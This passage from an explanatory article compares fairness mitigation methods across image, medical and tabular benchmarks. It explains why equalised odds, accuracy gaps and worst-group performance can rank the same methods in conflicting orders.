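GapReg ranks second of the 13 methods on equalised odds but 12th on worst-group performance. Group DRO, which is designed to help the worst-served group, ranks first on the gap, fifth on worst-group performance and joint tenth on equalised odds.

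Tan and colleagues checked their rankings with the Friedman test, which looks for consistent differences between methods across datasets, and the Nemenyi test, which then compares the methods in pairs. With 13 methods and six datasets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 7.4 places for the Nemenyi test to count the difference as significant. No method in the table differs from standard training by that much on any of the three measures. MCDP comes closest, ranking 5.5 places ahead on equalised odds. The methods may still differ, because such a test has little power with only six or seven datasets, but the benchmark doesn't support a general claim that any of them beats well-tuned standard training.

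The benchmark also counts how often each method helped or harmed the two groups on test data, compared with standard training. Of the 90 combinations of method and dataset, both groups gained in 29 and both lost in 39. The worse-served group gained while the other lost in nine, and the reverse happened in 13. These outcomes were hard to predict, because the result on validation data matched the result on test data only about half the time.

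### Why the rankings reverse

Each method improves the quantity it optimises, and other measures may count the side effects as harm, as a benefit or not at all. GapReg and MCDP both minimise

prediction loss + λ × disparity,

where λ sets how much the disparity counts. Any change that makes the groups' predictions more alike reduces the second term, including a change that makes both groups' predictions worse.

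About 14% of the lesions in HAM10000 are malignant, so a model that gave every image a score of 14% would have an average log loss of about 0.405 and no disparity. Suppose a more useful model has a log loss of 0.25 and a disparity of 0.10. Its total, log loss plus λ times disparity, is lower only while λ is below 1.55. Above that, the model that gives every image the same score has the lower total. Tan and colleagues tried values of λ up to 5. In practice, training usually stops somewhere between these two models, with scores that still rank patients but less well.

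How harmful MCDP looks on HAM10000 depends on the measure. It lowered worst-group AUC by 4.4 points and the other group's AUC by 5.4 points. The gap therefore narrowed by one point, so MCDP looks better than standard training to anyone who checks only the gap. The equalised odds score doesn't reflect the loss, because it depends on whether the groups' rates match, not on how good they are.

The gap can also make a harmless method look worse. On FairFace, where the task is to classify race and the groups are men and women, RandAugment raised accuracy by 1.4 points for the worse-served group and 1.9 points for the other, so the gap widened from 0.9 points to 1.4. Across all seven datasets, RandAugment never lowered accuracy or AUC for either group by more than a rounding error, but the gap widened on five, always by less than a point.

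A change to a mitigation method can improve one measure and worsen another. When Tan and colleagues added RandAugment to MCDP on HAM10000, worst-group AUC recovered from 80.3% to 84.4%, but the equalised odds score fell from 99.5 to 92.8. The same combination slightly improved both accuracy and equalised odds on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, so the conflict between measures depends on the data as well as the penalty.

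A different explanation applies to Group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss on the training data. This need not maximise the lowest group accuracy on new data. Group DRO lowered test accuracy or AUC for both groups on five of the seven datasets. On CelebA, the worse-served group lost 0.3 points and the other group lost 0.7, so the method narrowed the gap but lowered the minimum it was meant to raise.

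Changing the rule for selecting models can reverse the ranking of methods even when the measure stays the same. Under the selection rules that Tan and colleagues used on HAM10000, group DRO had a worst-group AUC of 84.0% and standard training had 84.7%. If they had instead picked the models with the highest overall AUC, group DRO would have had 85.2% and standard training 83.6%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but a benchmark that reported only one of them would still rank one method above the other.

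### Vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, without training them on the benchmark's datasets. They used open models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the conflict between measures does not depend on a model's age.

The averages for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, over the five datasets without skin lesions, favour a different size for each purpose:

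| Model | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalised odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.4% | 75.7% | **2.9 points** | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 72.7% | 68.2% | 7.7 points | **95.7** |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | **78.4%** | **76.3%** | 3.4 points | 95.5 |

The 32B model's poor averages come mostly from CelebA. With one wording of the question about whether the person appeared to have wavy hair, it was right for only 33.5% of people overall and 15.2% of the group it did worse on. The accuracy gap was 31.3 points, but the equalised odds score was 98.6, far above the 81.9 for standard training.

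A model would get these figures by predicting wavy hair for nearly everyone. About 32% of the photographs show wavy hair, so a model that always predicted it would be 32% accurate. Like the clinic that declared everyone healthy, that model would satisfy equalised odds, and its accuracy gap would equal the difference in base rates between the groups.

Larger models were more accurate on average, but their accuracy gaps did not reliably shrink. LLaVA-1.6's average accuracy rose from 68.2% at 7 billion parameters to 70.8% at 34 billion, and its equalised odds score rose from 87.9 to 93.7, but its accuracy gap nearly doubled, from 3.9 points to 7.3. The larger model did better on every measure in the table above except the gap.

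### Earlier results from medical imaging

An earlier paper, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), had already shown the conflict between equalised odds and worst-group performance. It compared standard training with nine other methods on two large collections of chest X-rays. Four methods aimed for equalised odds, and three aimed to improve results for the worst-served group. The other two were simple baselines. One repeated images from smaller groups so that every group had equal weight, and the other trained a separate model for each group.

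No method significantly beat the balanced baseline on worst-group performance. Group DRO did about as well, while JTT and a related adversarial method did worse and were less well calibrated. The main results are for predicting that an X-ray has no abnormal finding, but results for collapsed lungs and fractures were similar.

At first, the methods aimed at equalised odds seemed to have little effect. Zhang and colleagues had chosen settings for every method by worst-group AUC, which selected models with a weak penalty. They then increased the penalty step by step for three of the methods. With a strong enough penalty, all three achieved equalised odds between ethnic groups, but AUC dropped substantially and calibration error rose. No group's overall performance improved at any penalty strength. When recall rose for a group, its true negative rate fell.

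Someone who chose models by worst-group AUC would therefore conclude that these methods barely affect equalised odds, even though they can equalise the rates. Someone who chose by equalised odds would conclude that the methods work almost perfectly and miss the worse performance for every group.

The choice of measure also affected which group appeared disadvantaged. At a single threshold, the standard model had higher recall for Black patients than for white patients but a lower true negative rate. A positive prediction here means "no finding", so the lower true negative rate means the model missed disease more often in Black patients. AUC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the groups.

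Errors in the labels also weaken these comparisons. A program extracted the labels from written reports, and when a radiologist checked 1,200 reports labelled "no finding", only 64.1% of those labels were correct. The labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 and over, for whom the models also did worst, so a method that narrowed the age gap might partly be fitting label errors.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) found a similar result in *MEDFAIR*, a broader medical benchmark. They compared standard training with ten other methods on ten datasets, including X-rays, eye scans, brain scans and skin photographs. They trained more than 7,000 models and ranked the methods on worst-group AUC, the AUC gap and overall AUC. No method significantly beat standard training on any of these measures, whether the test data resembled the training data or came from other hospitals or scanners.

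SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and doesn't use group labels, ranked highest for both worst-group and overall AUC. Methods of this type often improved results for every group, but Zong and colleagues noticed that they could also widen the gap, much as RandAugment did in the later benchmark.

One proposal is to choose the measure by what the model is for. In diagnosis, a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another, so worst-group accuracy is the better guide. When a model allocates something scarce, such as intensive care beds, a gain for one group means a loss for another, so the accuracy gap matters more. This distinction is useful but doesn't cover every case. A screening model can also allocate scarce follow-up appointments, and a model that allocates beds less accurately than it could will waste them whichever group receives them.

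For standard training, the rule for choosing a model mattered more than most of the mitigation methods. Zong and colleagues compared three rules. One rule took the models that no other model dominated and chose the one with the highest worst-group AUC. Its average rank for worst-group AUC on test data was about 1.5, compared with about 2.5 for choosing by overall performance, a significant difference. It did not significantly reduce overall AUC.

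### Tabular data

Gardner and colleagues found a similar problem on tabular data. They tested fairness and robustness methods alongside ordinary ensembles of decision trees, with four groups per dataset formed from two attributes. Besides accuracy, they measured conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss on a fixed share of cases with the highest loss. Some robust methods minimise CVaR.

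Several robust models had a good CVaR and poor accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly and gives the correct answer a probability of only 5% in each of the other ten. Its average log loss on the worst tenth of cases is 3.0. A model that gives both answers a probability of 50% in every case has a loss of 0.69. The second model therefore has the better CVaR at 10%, although it can do no better than guessing.

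Gardner and colleagues call models that do well on one measure and badly on others "metric-brittle". When they used CVaR instead of overall accuracy to select models trained with group DRO and a related robust method, worst-group accuracy fell significantly on several datasets. It hardly changed for XGBoost, a tree-based method.

The tree-based models matched or beat the fairness and robustness methods on all eight datasets in overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap. A fairness method and a robust method each had a higher best worst-group accuracy than the trees on one dataset, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trees also trained much faster. On the largest dataset, training about 12,000 XGBoost models took one day on an ordinary processor, while training 3,250 robust neural networks took 58 days of GPU time.

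This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the robust methods all used neural networks, which tend to do worse on tabular data. Gardner and colleagues think the trees probably do well on small groups because their overall accuracy is high. A robust method that worked with trees might do even better.

On tabular data, fairness methods can also trade one type of error for another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the methods tended to raise both the true positive and false positive rates of disadvantaged groups, and to lower both rates for advantaged groups. Lowering the decision threshold for disadvantaged groups and raising it for advantaged groups would have the same effect. Equal opportunity compares only true positive rates across groups, so it would miss the change in false positive rates that equalised odds includes.

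The weight a measure gives to positives can affect the size of a loss as well as the ranking of methods. In Tomar's audit, equalised-odds thresholds lowered worst-group accuracy far more than worst-group balanced accuracy.

Even two versions of the same simulated task can favour different methods. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) ranked standard training and four fairness methods by one combined score for performance and another for fairness. In the offline version, an equalised odds constraint came first for performance in 14 of 16 scenarios, and a demographic parity constraint came first for fairness in all 16. In the online version, the equalised odds constraint never came first for performance, but the demographic parity constraint still came first for fairness in 15 scenarios.

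### Where the measures agree

Worst-group accuracy usually rises with overall accuracy. In all six image datasets compared above, the method with the best worst-group performance also had the best overall performance. Gardner and colleagues calculated the correlation between worst-group and overall accuracy across settings of each model type on each dataset, and the median was 0.87. The median correlation between the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps was 0.79.

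The choice within each pair can still matter despite these correlations. A search over settings produces many poor models, and a model that has learned little does badly both overall and for the worst-served group. Such models raise the correlation even if the two measures disagree about the best few. Gardner and colleagues also compared methods using four groups of people. With attribute-label groups, which they did not use, worst-group accuracy can rise while overall accuracy falls.

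Some methods improve every measure on some datasets. On Waterbirds, FSCL, GapReg, MCDP, DFR and OxonFair all beat standard training on all five of Tan and colleagues' measures. The methods are correcting a shortcut on this dataset, so the measures are less likely to conflict.

MCDP had the lowest worst-group AUC of the 14 methods on one skin dataset, HAM10000, and the highest on another, Fitzpatrick17k, where the groups are people with lighter and darker skin. On Fitzpatrick17k it beat standard training on all five measures, and its gain of 2.1 points in worst-group AUC was more than three standard errors. RandAugment, FSCL and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, also improved all five measures there. A penalty for disparity can therefore accompany better predictions, though not on every dataset.

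FSCL comes closest to doing well on everything. On average it ranks better than standard training for worst-group performance, the gap and equalised odds, and it improved all five measures on Facet, Fitzpatrick17k and Waterbirds. But on CelebA it lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points and widened the gap, and on HAM10000 its equalised odds score was slightly lower than standard training's.

*OxEnsemble* (2025) reports a more decisive win for its method, which combines several models and outperformed all the others it was compared with on both HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, with two different networks. The ranking uses the area under a curve of fairness against accuracy, measured relative to standard training. This favours methods that offer good trade-offs at many settings, but a method can rank first without having the best worst-group AUC or equalised odds score at the setting a hospital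 would use.

The source of the bias can matter as much as the measure. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) ranked five methods on four fairness measures in simulations that varied one kind of bias at a time. A method based on counterfactual utility ranked well when the bias was in the labels but worst when the bias came from measuring a feature through a distorted proxy. With another form of distortion, every method left a substantial disparity.
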